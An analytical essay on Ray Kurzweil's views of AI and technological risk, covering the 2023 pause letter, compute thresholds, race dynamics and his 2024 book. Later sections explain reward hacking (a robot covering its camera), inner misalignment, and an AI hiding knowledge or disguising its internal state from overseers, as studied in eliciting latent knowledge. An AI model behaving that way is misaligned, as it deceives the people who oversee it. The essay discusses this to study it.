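In September 2017 Musk was warning that competition over AI could cause a third world war, while Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called such talk irresponsible. In *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, Lev-Ram (2017) asked Kurzweil about the dispute for *Fortune*. He replied that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, the same three fields as in his 2005 book, were "potentially existential risks". He added that, historically, technology had helped people more than it had hurt them. Both statements can be true,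 but the second does not make the first less serious, because a technology can bring benefits for years before it causes a catastrophe.

Kurzweil discussed the dangers at greater length in 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*. When Fridman, a computer scientist, asked which danger worried him most, Kurzweil said it was hard to choose. He mentioned misinformation on social networks and nuclear war, which he thought humanity would probably avoid. He also described gray goo and an engineered virus that would spread for about a month before anyone had symptoms. He reasoned that no natural virus can be both highly contagious and deadly enough to wipe out humanity, because if one could, people would not exist.

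Kurzweil was more hopeful about defences. He noted that Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days and then tested it for ten months, and he expected computer simulations eventually to cut testing to days as well. This would remove one of the main weaknesses in his comparison between biological and computer viruses. But the two-day design relied on years of earlier coronavirus research, and simulating a whole human body is much harder than choosing a genetic sequence, as he partly acknowledged.

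The dangers Kurzweil listed in his answer to Fridman had changed little since 2005, but he did not mention unfriendly AI, which he had then ranked as the most serious. He did say that his next book would have a chapter on the perils of advanced AI, so the omission does not prove that he had stopped worrying. But it fits the way he had come to speak about AI in public, as something people might misuse and seldom as something that might act against them.

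Kurzweil came closest to the older worry when Fridman asked whether AI would destroy jobs. He said the answer depended on how quickly people could merge with AI. If systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, overcame their main problems before people had enhanced their own intelligence, he said, "that might be a negative scenario". He later added that people would find it hard to compete with AI without a fast connection to the brain.

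His own forecasts imply such a period. He expected human-level AI in 2029, and when a questioner at the Council on Foreign Relations imagined brains connected to the cloud by 2030, Kurzweil corrected the date to 2035. He told Fridman that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling every six months, partly because companies were spending more on it. If that rate continued, training compute would grow about 4,000-fold in the roughly six years before people could begin to catch up.

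## Why Kurzweil refused to sign the 2023 pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil had taken part in the Institute's 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, but he refused to sign the letter. His short reply is the clearest example of how he applies his general views on restraint to an actual proposal.

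### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a "public and verifiable" pause by all the main developers. If they could not arrange one quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. It did not call for a halt to AI research in general.

The signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. The 2017 principles had called for planning in proportion to the danger, and they thought this was not happening. They also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that it might at some point be important for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training, and said that this point had arrived.

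During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Any system that met the rules was supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted governments to create AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that all this would take longer than six months, but the Institute hoped a pause would create the political will for it.

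The letter's precedents are limits on human cloning, changes to inherited human DNA, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. These limits have a mixed record. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, and the American government stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014 but resumed three years later. Still, most scientists observed the limits, and democracies imposed them without becoming the totalitarian states that Kurzweil thought broad bans would require, though far less money was at stake than in AI.

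The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) reported its release, and 27,565 by 5 May. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Stephen Omohundro, who had warned the 2007 Singularity Summit about self-improving AI.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2023) gave his reasons in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, a two-paragraph statement dated April 2023 that the website Singularity Hub published on 5 May. He called the letter's criterion, "more powerful than GPT-4", too vague to be practical, and warned that those who agreed to a pause might "fall far behind corporations or nations that disagree". He pointed to AI's great benefits in medicine, education, renewable energy and many other fields. He believed people could address the signatories' safety concerns "in a more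 tailored way" without holding up this research.

Kurzweil did not name any tailored measures. He cited his part in drafting the 2017 principles as evidence that he took safety seriously. The signatories had cited the same principles and complained that laboratories were not following them, so he needed to explain how to make the laboratories comply.

He also had commercial ties that readers might have wanted to know about. He had worked for Google since 2012, and Google was one of the few companies the pause would have affected, but the reply describes him only as an inventor, author and futurist. Singularity Group (2023), which issued the reply as a press release on 9 May, did disclose that he was its co-founder and a board member. The company runs programmes on "exponential technology" for executives, investors and officials, so it benefits from enthusiasm about rapid progress.

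These interests probably do not explain his answer. He had rejected broad bans in 2000, twelve years before he joined Google, and three researchers at DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company, signed the letter. A pause may not even have hurt Google, which had no model as strong as GPT-4 that spring and could have used the six months to catch up. Some signatories had interests of their own. Musk had registered a rival company, xAI, earlier in the month the letter came out.

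### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

Kurzweil was right that the letter's wording was vague. One model may be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at translation, and nobody can be sure how capable a model will be until it is trained. The Future of Life Institute answered this objection on 31 March by suggesting that the pause apply to training runs above a certain total amount of computation, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power.

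Developers can estimate this total before they start. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by both numbers gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵.

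Governments soon adopted thresholds of this kind to decide which developers had extra duties, but they did not ban anyone from training a model.

| | US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | EU AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in operations | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁵ |
| Compared with the estimate for GPT-4 | about five times as much | about half as much |
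| Duties above the threshold | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Status in December 2026 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |

California adopted the American figure of 10²⁶ in a 2025 law, so it outlived the order.

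The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that it goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms were halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over six months, that reduces the requirement by a factor of 1.7, which is tolerable for a pause. Over three years the factor is about 23, and a model far below the threshold could be as capable as an earlier one that exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3, which was well under the EU threshold, performed about as well as GPT-4o, an improved version of GPT-4, with roughly a sixth of the computation estimated for the original GPT-4.

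Developers have also learned to improve models without much more initial training. They can let a model reason longer before it answers, or train a small model on the output of a large one. A small specialised model may also be dangerous, so the American order set a lower threshold for biology. To address these problems, the EU treats its threshold as a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

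Vagueness was therefore a good reason to ask for a redraft, but not to reject the proposal. A computing threshold would have been crude but workable for six months. Kurzweil was well placed to suggest one, since he had spent decades measuring technological progress in calculations per second.

### The race between developers

Kurzweil's warning about falling behind is more serious. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause. Each would most like to continue while the other pauses, because it would then win the market. Its second choice is a joint pause, its third is a dangerous race, and its last is to pause alone. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

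| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 1, B scores 4 |
| **A continues** | A scores 4, B scores 1 | A scores 2, B scores 2 |

A and B each score one point more by continuing, whatever the other does. So both continue and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It supports Kurzweil's claim that a purely voluntary pause would probably fail, even if every developer wanted one.

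A shared rule can change the result. If a government catches violators with probability *p* and imposes a penalty of *f* points, a developer that continues loses *p* × *f* points on average. Pausing is the better choice for both developers whenever *p* × *f* is greater than one. If inspectors catch half of all violations, for example, the penalty has to be more than two points.

Verification can help even without a penalty, because a developer that discovers cheating can resume training. Suppose that points build up evenly over a six-month pause and that B discovers A's violation after a fraction *t* of it. A scores at a rate of 4 until then and 2 afterwards, for a total of 2 + 2*t*. A would get 3 points for honouring the pause, so cheating leaves A worse off if B discovers it in less than three months. But verification alone does not get a pause started, because a developer that expects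 its rival to continue from the first day will continue too.

The scores are also open to dispute. The Future of Life Institute maintained that nobody "wins" by developing a powerful AI that may be uncontrollable. If developers believed this, the score for continuing alone might fall from 4 to 2.5. A would then prefer to pause as long as B paused, and each would need only reliable assurance that the other would pause. But developers disagree about the danger. A developer that considers it small will still think racing is worthwhile, and its rivals know this.

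The signatories had anticipated much of Kurzweil's objection. They asked for a verifiable pause that included all the main developers, with a government moratorium as the fallback, and his reply mentions none of these terms. His argument works well against a pause by a few conscientious companies, but they did not propose that. It works better against the international part of their plan, because an American moratorium would not bind a Chinese company and the signatories did not explain how governments would agree on a shared moratorium.

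The Institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Whether that is true depends on the size of the lead. If a developer is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed while its rival continues as before, the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months. A six-month lead would therefore last six months under a complete pause and a year at half speed. Chinese models did not clearly match GPT-4 until 2024, more than a year after its release, so the Institute was probably right about China in 2023. The same pause would be riskier now that the best Chinese models are only months behind.

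"Far behind" also seems too strong for a delay of this length. Kurzweil said in 2022 that the computation used to train the largest models doubled every six months. At that rate, a company that paused alone for six months would return one doubling behind its competitors, a real disadvantage but one it could make up by spending more. After two years, the gap would grow to a factor of sixteen, and the signatories had asked for "at least" six months without saying who would decide when to resume.

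Kurzweil did not mention that a pause would be hard to verify, which would have strengthened his case. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they are much easier to find than a secret biology laboratory. But inspectors would also have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for customers. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a strategy in which the research organisation RAND urges the United States to develop technology for verifying possible AI agreements.

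### Benefits and tailored measures

Few people dispute that AI can bring large benefits in medicine, education and energy, but most of the research behind those benefits did not depend on training a model larger than GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. In *Stop!*, a plea to the leading developers, Ralston (2026) argues that specialised models can provide many of the benefits. One of his examples is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By Epoch AI's estimates, training AlphaFold 2 took less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so the pause would not have affected it.

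Kurzweil could reply that general models have since become useful in research too. The AI systems that have helped prove famous mathematical conjectures came from the line of development that the signatories wanted to pause. Halting that work for many years in 2023 would have long delayed those results, but a six-month halt would have delayed them by about six months, or less if researchers had used the time to improve their algorithms.

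The tailored approach is harder to assess because Kurzweil did not describe it. He may have meant something like the fine-grained relinquishment of his 2005 book, which means giving up only a technology's dangerous applications, but this is harder to do with general-purpose AI than with nanotechnology. For instance, the same ability to find flaws in software helps users repair them or exploit them, and a developer cannot easily remove one use and keep the other.

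More specific proposals appeared in 2026, many of them from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wants leading laboratories to give independent evaluators offices, laptops and the kind of access employees have. He also wants international agreements, which he ranks by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.

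None of these measures would stop research on medicine or energy, and Kurzweil could have suggested similar ones in 2023. But his objection about competition applies to them too, because a company that admits inspectors and obeys a speed limit falls behind one that does neither. Tailored measures reduce that disadvantage, so they may be easier to agree on, but they still need verification and a rule that applies to everyone.

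### Kurzweil's own standard for a moratorium

In 2005 Kurzweil had accepted that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" might occasionally be necessary. The pause met most of this standard. It was meant to be temporary, and it targeted one activity that only a handful of companies could carry out. The letter did not define that activity well, but by the end of March, before the date on Kurzweil's reply, the Institute had suggested a way to define it.

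Kurzweil and the Future of Life Institute both admired the 1975 Asilomar conference, but the comparison is less favourable to the letter. The biologists only had to agree on how to contain modified organisms, and they already knew how to build secure laboratories. The signatories of 2023 wanted AI systems that were safe beyond reasonable doubt, which nobody knew how to build. Six months would have been enough to agree on tests and reporting rules, but almost certainly not to learn how to build such systems, so developers could reasonably have feared that a temporary pause would become permanent.

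Kurzweil would have had a strong case if he had made this criticism, or if he had offered to support a pause with a computing threshold and a fixed end date. Instead, he pointed out real faults in the proposal and then rejected it, so it is hard to know what kind of AI moratorium he would accept, if any.

### No pause, then a debate about pacing

No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Musk publicly launched xAI in July, less than four months after signing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it.

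In 2026 the idea of slowing down gained support inside the industry. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. The blogger remarked that a pause would be convenient for a company that could go on collecting billions of dollars while its competitors stood still. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that in July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI if necessary. The same month, a group that included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a plan to develop superintelligence over what one member called "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says that a delay would give society more time to prepare.

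The largest shift came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling on developers to "pace the frontier". Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 letter. Three and a half years after Kurzweil rejected the pause, the leaders of the four biggest laboratories had accepted that development could be too fast.

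The following weeks gave Kurzweil's argument about competition a good deal of support. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and Berkowitz saw no similar movement there. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. As the payoff table would predict, endorsing a slowdown had not yet produced one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also analysed the call as a conflict between what is good for an individual and what is good for a group. The title of his essay, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive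 "AI Slowdown"* (2026), shows that he expected little of it.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. This is the closest any leading developer has come to what the signatories wanted. It is also a small test of Kurzweil's claim that those who pause fall far behind, but the result will not be known for some time. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the delay as part of a wider plan in which Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators and a speed limit on self-improvement.

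Governments also have more power over AI companies than Kurzweil's arguments suggest. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. The government did this quickly, with existing law and without controlling its citizens' lives. But it acted against only one company's finished products, for less than three weeks. Stopping every company from training new models would be much harder, and a government that can force companies to withdraw models at will may use that power for reasons other than safety.

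Competition law creates a problem that neither Kurzweil nor the signatories discussed. A joint promise by rival companies to slow down may be what is needed to avoid a dangerous race, but it also resembles a cartel that restricts output. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while ABC News reported Altman's view that companies could begin safety work without one. A government rule would largely avoid this problem, which is a point in favour of the moratorium the signatories had proposed as a fallback.

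International efforts have advanced least. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said they also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. Even if both governments keep to it, this would restrict how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. The talks weaken the assumption that China would refuse to discuss any limits, but they have not produced the verified, shared rule that would remove the incentive to race.

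### What Kurzweil has signed and said since

Kurzweil did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares this risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The list of signatories gives Kurzweil's position as principal researcher and "AI visionary" at Google, an employer he had not mentioned in his reply to the pause letter.

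Kurzweil's signature on the statement is good evidence that he still took the danger seriously, although he seldom mentioned unfriendly AI in interviews. Signing it did not directly conflict with his refusal to support the pause, because the statement recommends no particular policy. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it while their companies kept training larger models. Bill McKibben, whose case for giving up further technology Kurzweil had opposed in 2005, also signed it.

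The comparison with nuclear war is still a problem for Kurzweil. Governments have reduced that danger partly through test bans, weapons limits and inspections, which all restrict what countries may build. Amodei used the same comparison in September 2026, when he likened a speed limit on AI to the treaties that capped missile numbers. Someone who puts AI in the same category as nuclear war should at least explain why similar limits would not work for AI.

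Kurzweil does not appear to have taken a public position on any of the 2026 proposals. In a 2024 interview quoted by PC Gamer, he said that people should monitor what AI is doing, but that "just being against it is not sensible" because the advantages are so profound. This answers people who want no AI at all, but not those who want to develop it more slowly. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed his views in November. He spoke about merging with AI and repeated his old argument that it comes from human civilisation and "did not come from Mars". The magazine identified him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, so he now also has a professional interest in the merger he recommends.

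## The 2024 sequel and its cautious optimism

Kurzweil set out his current view of the dangers in *The Singularity is Nearer*, published on 25 June 2024. The chapter on them, "Peril", starts on page 267 and runs for twenty pages, compared with more than thirty in the 2005 book. On the day of publication, Time magazine ran an adapted version of his argument about AI as *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024).

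A 2025 review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists four perils in the book: nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI. According to the reviewer, Kurzweil had already proposed most of the remedies in 2005, including the nanotechnological immune system. Laboratories would also sequence a new virus in about a day and use AI to help design vaccines. Kurzweil thinks AI could improve the command systems for nuclear weapons, making a faulty sensor less likely to cause a launch.

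The reviewer reports that Kurzweil divides the danger from AI into misuse, outer misalignment and inner misalignment. In misuse, an AI does what its operators want, but they want to harm others. Researchers usually define outer misalignment as a fault in the objective that people give an AI. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt may learn to cover the camera. Inner misalignment is a fault in what the AI learns despite a sound objective. A robot trained only in rooms with dirt along the walls might learn to head for walls rather than dirt.

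This is more precise than Kurzweil's 2005 category of unfriendly AI. It also shows that giving many people access to AI would not address either kind of misalignment, because every user would have a copy of the same faulty system.

### Dual use and autonomous weapons

Kurzweil begins the Time essay with a declaration from early 2023, in which the United States urged other countries to adopt sensible policies on military AI and to keep nuclear weapons under human control. He thinks "human control" is vaguer than it sounds. If people authorised a future AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, it would need some freedom to choose its methods, because missiles can arrive within half an hour. One method would be to destroy the enemy's missiles before launch. Kurzweil concludes that an AI with enough general ability to defeat a nuclear attack could also carry one out.

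Kurzweil calls AI "inherently dual-use" and gives the example of a drone bringing medicine to a hospital when rain has made the roads impassable. The same drone could later bring a bomb. This dual use makes fine-grained relinquishment difficult, as it does for AI that finds flaws in software. Governments can still forbid bombing a hospital, but such a law deters only people who expect to be caught.

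Kurzweil also doubts that countries will agree to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He suggests that readers facing an enemy's AI-controlled war machines would want their own side to have something more intelligent. He considers this the main reason the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban, has made little headway. China was the only major military power to endorse the campaign, in 2018, but it later explained that it supported a ban on using the weapons, not on developing them. Kurzweil suspects that China's motives were mostly strategic, since autonomous weapons could give the United States and its allies an advantage.

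His question assumes that the enemy is ignoring the ban, so it is mainly an argument against one side giving up the weapons alone. Supporters of a treaty would answer that inspections could give each side some confidence in the other. But inspections would be difficult, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only by a software update. Kurzweil's doubts are therefore more convincing here than about the 2023 pause, which would have covered training runs in a few very large data centres.

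The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines gives both sides some support. More than 160 countries joined, and the use and sale of mines fell sharply even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving because they feared Russia. A partial ban can do a lot of good in peacetime, but it is weakest among countries that expect to fight a country outside it.

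### Human control after merger

Merging with AI would make human control still harder to define. Kurzweil expects that, from the 2030s, brain-computer interfaces will add a nonbiological part to people's decision-making. He expects this part to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same, so that human thinking will be "largely nonbiological" by the late 2030s. He asks where the human decision will lie then.

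This timetable requires the first interfaces to be very powerful. In 2017 Kurzweil predicted that people would connect their brains to the cloud in 2035. If the artificial part doubled in capacity every year from then on, it could equal the biological brain by 2039 only if it began with at least one-sixteenth of the brain's capacity. If it began with a thousandth, it would take until 2045.

The difficulty is also less urgent than Kurzweil suggests. His own dates leave about six years between human-level AI and merger, and during those years anyone can still tell a person from a machine. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions, like the one the US Treasury Secretary described after the Shenzhen talks, would be fairly clear during that period. Its main weakness would be that people might approve an AI's recommendations without properly examining them.

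Once people had merged with AI, who could alter their thoughts would matter more than what those thoughts ran on. A company that supplied the artificial part of someone's mind might be able to monitor, update or withdraw it. If the system had the wrong goals, those goals would influence the user from inside their own mind.

Kurzweil sensibly concludes that people should not rely on "the unstable distinction between humans and AI" and should concentrate on making AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing. But this undermines his older claim that AI will share human values because it will become part of humanity. If merging with an AI is safe only when the AI already has acceptable goals, those goals must come from something other than the merger.

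### Why explanations may not be enough

Kurzweil then discusses the 2017 Asilomar principles, which he says have already been very influential. He highlights the principles that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and that an AI involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. He sees both "closely reflected" in the voluntary commitments that leading technology companies made in July 2023 and in President Biden's executive order that October.

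That gives the principles too much credit. The companies promised to test their systems, protect them from theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and report on what their models could do. None of their commitments covered courts or required them to explain harmful decisions.

Kurzweil expects that people will be unable to fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them. He gives the example of a Go program that plays much better than any human and can explain its strategy. Even the best player in the world, without artificial enhancement, would not entirely grasp the explanation.

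People can sometimes check a decision without understanding it. Anyone can see whether a Go program has won its game, and a proof-checking program can confirm a mathematical proof that no human has followed from beginning to end. Checking is much harder when the result takes years to appear or a mistake is irreversible, as it would be if an AI recommended a military strategy or a change to the atmosphere. Governments might want a superintelligence's advice most on decisions like these.

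### Eliciting latent knowledge

Kurzweil's main technical suggestion is eliciting latent knowledge, a line of research he calls promising. It aims to make an AI answer questions with all the relevant information it has, instead of what it predicts people want to hear. He expects answers that merely please people to become a growing risk as AI systems become more powerful.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, described the problem in 2021 with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. It predicts what will happen if it operates the machinery in various ways, and its owners choose a plan that it predicts will end with the cameras showing the diamond in place. But if a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the owners would still see a diamond, even though the AI might have predicted the theft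 and have that information somewhere inside it.

The owners could train a second program, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases in which they already knew the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- One translates what the AI knows into plain language, so it would report the theft.
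- The other works out what a person watching the cameras would believe, so it would answer that the diamond is safe.

The reporters give different answers only when the camera footage has misled people, and people cannot supply correct answers for those cases. Ordinary training therefore cannot reliably produce the first reporter instead of the second. More examples do not help if humans can judge all of them. Researchers have proposed many partial solutions, such as favouring the simpler reporter, but a translator is not always simpler than a program that imitates a human observer.

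This research fits Kurzweil's Go example. People might never follow all of a superintelligence's reasoning, but they could still ask whether it expects that a plan would kill anyone. An honest answer would be more useful than a full explanation nobody could understand.

It also departs from his 2005 argument that a greater intelligence will always get around measures devised by a lesser one. Kurzweil does not withdraw that argument in the essay or explain why it would not apply to this research. A reporter is meant to warn people before they approve a plan, so it does not need to hold the AI back as a barrier does. But a sufficiently intelligent AI trying to mislead people might also learn to disguise its internal state, so the 2005 argument still has some force.

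### The arms race and early regulation

Kurzweil praises two other Asilomar principles, that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and that they should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He doubts that countries will follow them, because superintelligent AI could bring a decisive advantage in war and enormous economic benefits, which will give military powers strong incentives to race for it. He warns that a race would make misuse more likely and could lead developers to neglect alignment.

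In his 2023 reply to the pause letter, Kurzweil argued against pausing because those who did might fall far behind their competitors. A year later, he described the same competition as a danger. Both can be true, since a race can endanger everyone even when no one can safely quit alone. Together, they are a strong reason for an agreement that binds all the main competitors, but Kurzweil does not propose one.

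Kurzweil writes that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict" the development of any fundamental AI capability, especially because the idea behind general intelligence is so broad. He sees encouraging signs in several government initiatives. Twenty-eight countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on safe AI after a summit in Britain in November 2023, and in 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act and the United Nations adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

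Only the AI Act has legal force, and it applies only in Europe. The other two and the American declaration on military AI are statements of intent. They may help governments reach firmer agreements later, but they do not change the incentives Kurzweil had just described. He accepts that much will depend on how governments carry out these initiatives.

Kurzweil also expects early regulation to contain mistakes, so he thinks the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn and adapt. By that standard, the AI Act is not very reassuring. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026. If the computing power for the largest training runs doubled every six months, as Kurzweil estimated in 2022, it would have grown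 more than a thousandfold between those two dates.

Slow lawmaking is a concern on any view of AI, but especially on Kurzweil's, because he expects change to keep accelerating. He could reasonably want laws that set general duties and leave the details to an expert agency, which can revise them more quickly, but the essay doesn't propose this.

### The reasons for optimism

Kurzweil describes himself as "cautiously optimistic". Part of his reasoning repeats the 2005 chapter almost word for word, including the appeal to market acceptance and the claim that AI will reflect human values because "it will *be* us". But he now introduces the market argument more modestly, as "one hopeful argument".

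He also repeats the conclusion of his 2014 essay, that the most important way to keep AI safe is to protect and improve human governance and social institutions. Earlier in the new essay, though, he says the focus should be on making AI systems themselves safe and aligned. These priorities can support each other, since good institutions could fund alignment research and require companies to use it. But a government with limited money and attention would need to know which comes first, and Kurzweil gives conflicting answers.

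As in 2014, Kurzweil uses nuclear war as his historical example. When he was growing up, most people around him thought it was almost inevitable. He takes its avoidance as evidence that people can also use biotechnology, nanotechnology and superintelligent AI responsibly.

Finally, Kurzweil argues that AI will help people deal with the threats it creates. Because AI enhances intelligence regardless of the user's values, he wants its powers to be "broadly distributed", so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. Honigmann (2024), in the *Spectator* review *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, quotes the phrase as "equally distributed". Equal distribution would be a much more demanding goal, since a billion people can use an AI while one company keeps most of the computing power.

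### What changed between 2005 and 2024

The table compares the 2005 chapter with the Time essay and with an interview Kurzweil gave to the radio programme Science Friday shortly before the book came out.

| | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" | People are "not doomed to failure" in controlling the dangers, but will not fully understand a superintelligence |
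| **Technical safety work** | No purely technical strategy is workable | Developers should make AI safe and aligned, and some of the research is promising |
| **Markets** | The best environment for giving technology human values | One hopeful argument, with legal liability as a further incentive |
| **Government** | Should fund defences and approve medical ones faster, without secret control programmes | Should regulate and learn quickly from its mistakes |
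| **Moratoriums** | Short, well-defined ones may occasionally be necessary | None proposed, and basic AI capabilities are very difficult to restrict |
| **Merger** | Will help ensure that AI reflects human values | Will do the same, but will also blur the meaning of human control |

Kurzweil's views changed most on technical safety work. In 2005 he relied mainly on fostering tolerance and liberty in society, and admitted that this was vague. By 2024 he could name a research problem and say why it mattered. His public statements had been moving in this direction since the 2017 Asilomar conference. The field had also changed since 2005, when only a few people were studying how to control advanced AI and had no advanced AI to study.

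He also became friendlier to regulation. In the 2005 chapter he accepted that safety rules would remain appropriate, but mostly complained that they did harm by slowing medicine down. In the essay he presents a major technology law as good news, but doesn't say which of its provisions he supports.

He became less flexible about moratoriums, or at least less explicit. His 2005 programme for governments allowed for temporary halts, but the essay does not. It also contains no budget, whereas he had once asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year for defences. The essay is better informed about AI than the 2005 chapter, but it gives governments much less to act on.

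### The reviews

Several reviewers thought Kurzweil had not taken the dangers seriously enough. The Nautilus review *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* notes that he devotes about twenty pages to misaligned AI, engineered viruses and destructive nanobots, but "dismisses these as unlikely incidentals". Sarosiek's review essay, *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, finds the book thought-provoking but overly idealistic, and says it neglects the ethical, social and existential dilemmas of the profound changes it describes.

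The Nautilus criticism is too harsh if applied to the Time essay. Kurzweil does not call misalignment unlikely there, and he expects both deceptive answers and pressure to neglect safety. But he doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is, so readers can't tell whether "cautiously optimistic" means a one per cent chance of catastrophe or the nearly even odds that Joy once heard from him.

One early online reviewer disagreed with nothing in the book but complained that Kurzweil had not addressed Yudkowsky and Bostrom's arguments that AI is a very serious danger, or the biologist Kevin Esvelt's arguments about bioterrorism. Hibbard had made a similar complaint about how the first book dealt with the dangers of AI.

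The Time essay supports the complaint about AI. Kurzweil does not mention Yudkowsky or Bostrom, or discuss Bostrom's thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The omission is surprising because he had worked alongside both men and needs to answer their argument to justify his optimism.

Nathaniel Rich reviewed the book for the *New York Times* the day after it came out (Rich, 2024). He quotes Kurzweil's promise that life will become profoundly better "if we can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges", and replies that this "if" contains whole libraries. He also quotes a more general reassurance, "As this technology becomes more prevalent, society will adapt", and says that optimism taken this far "becomes fatalism".

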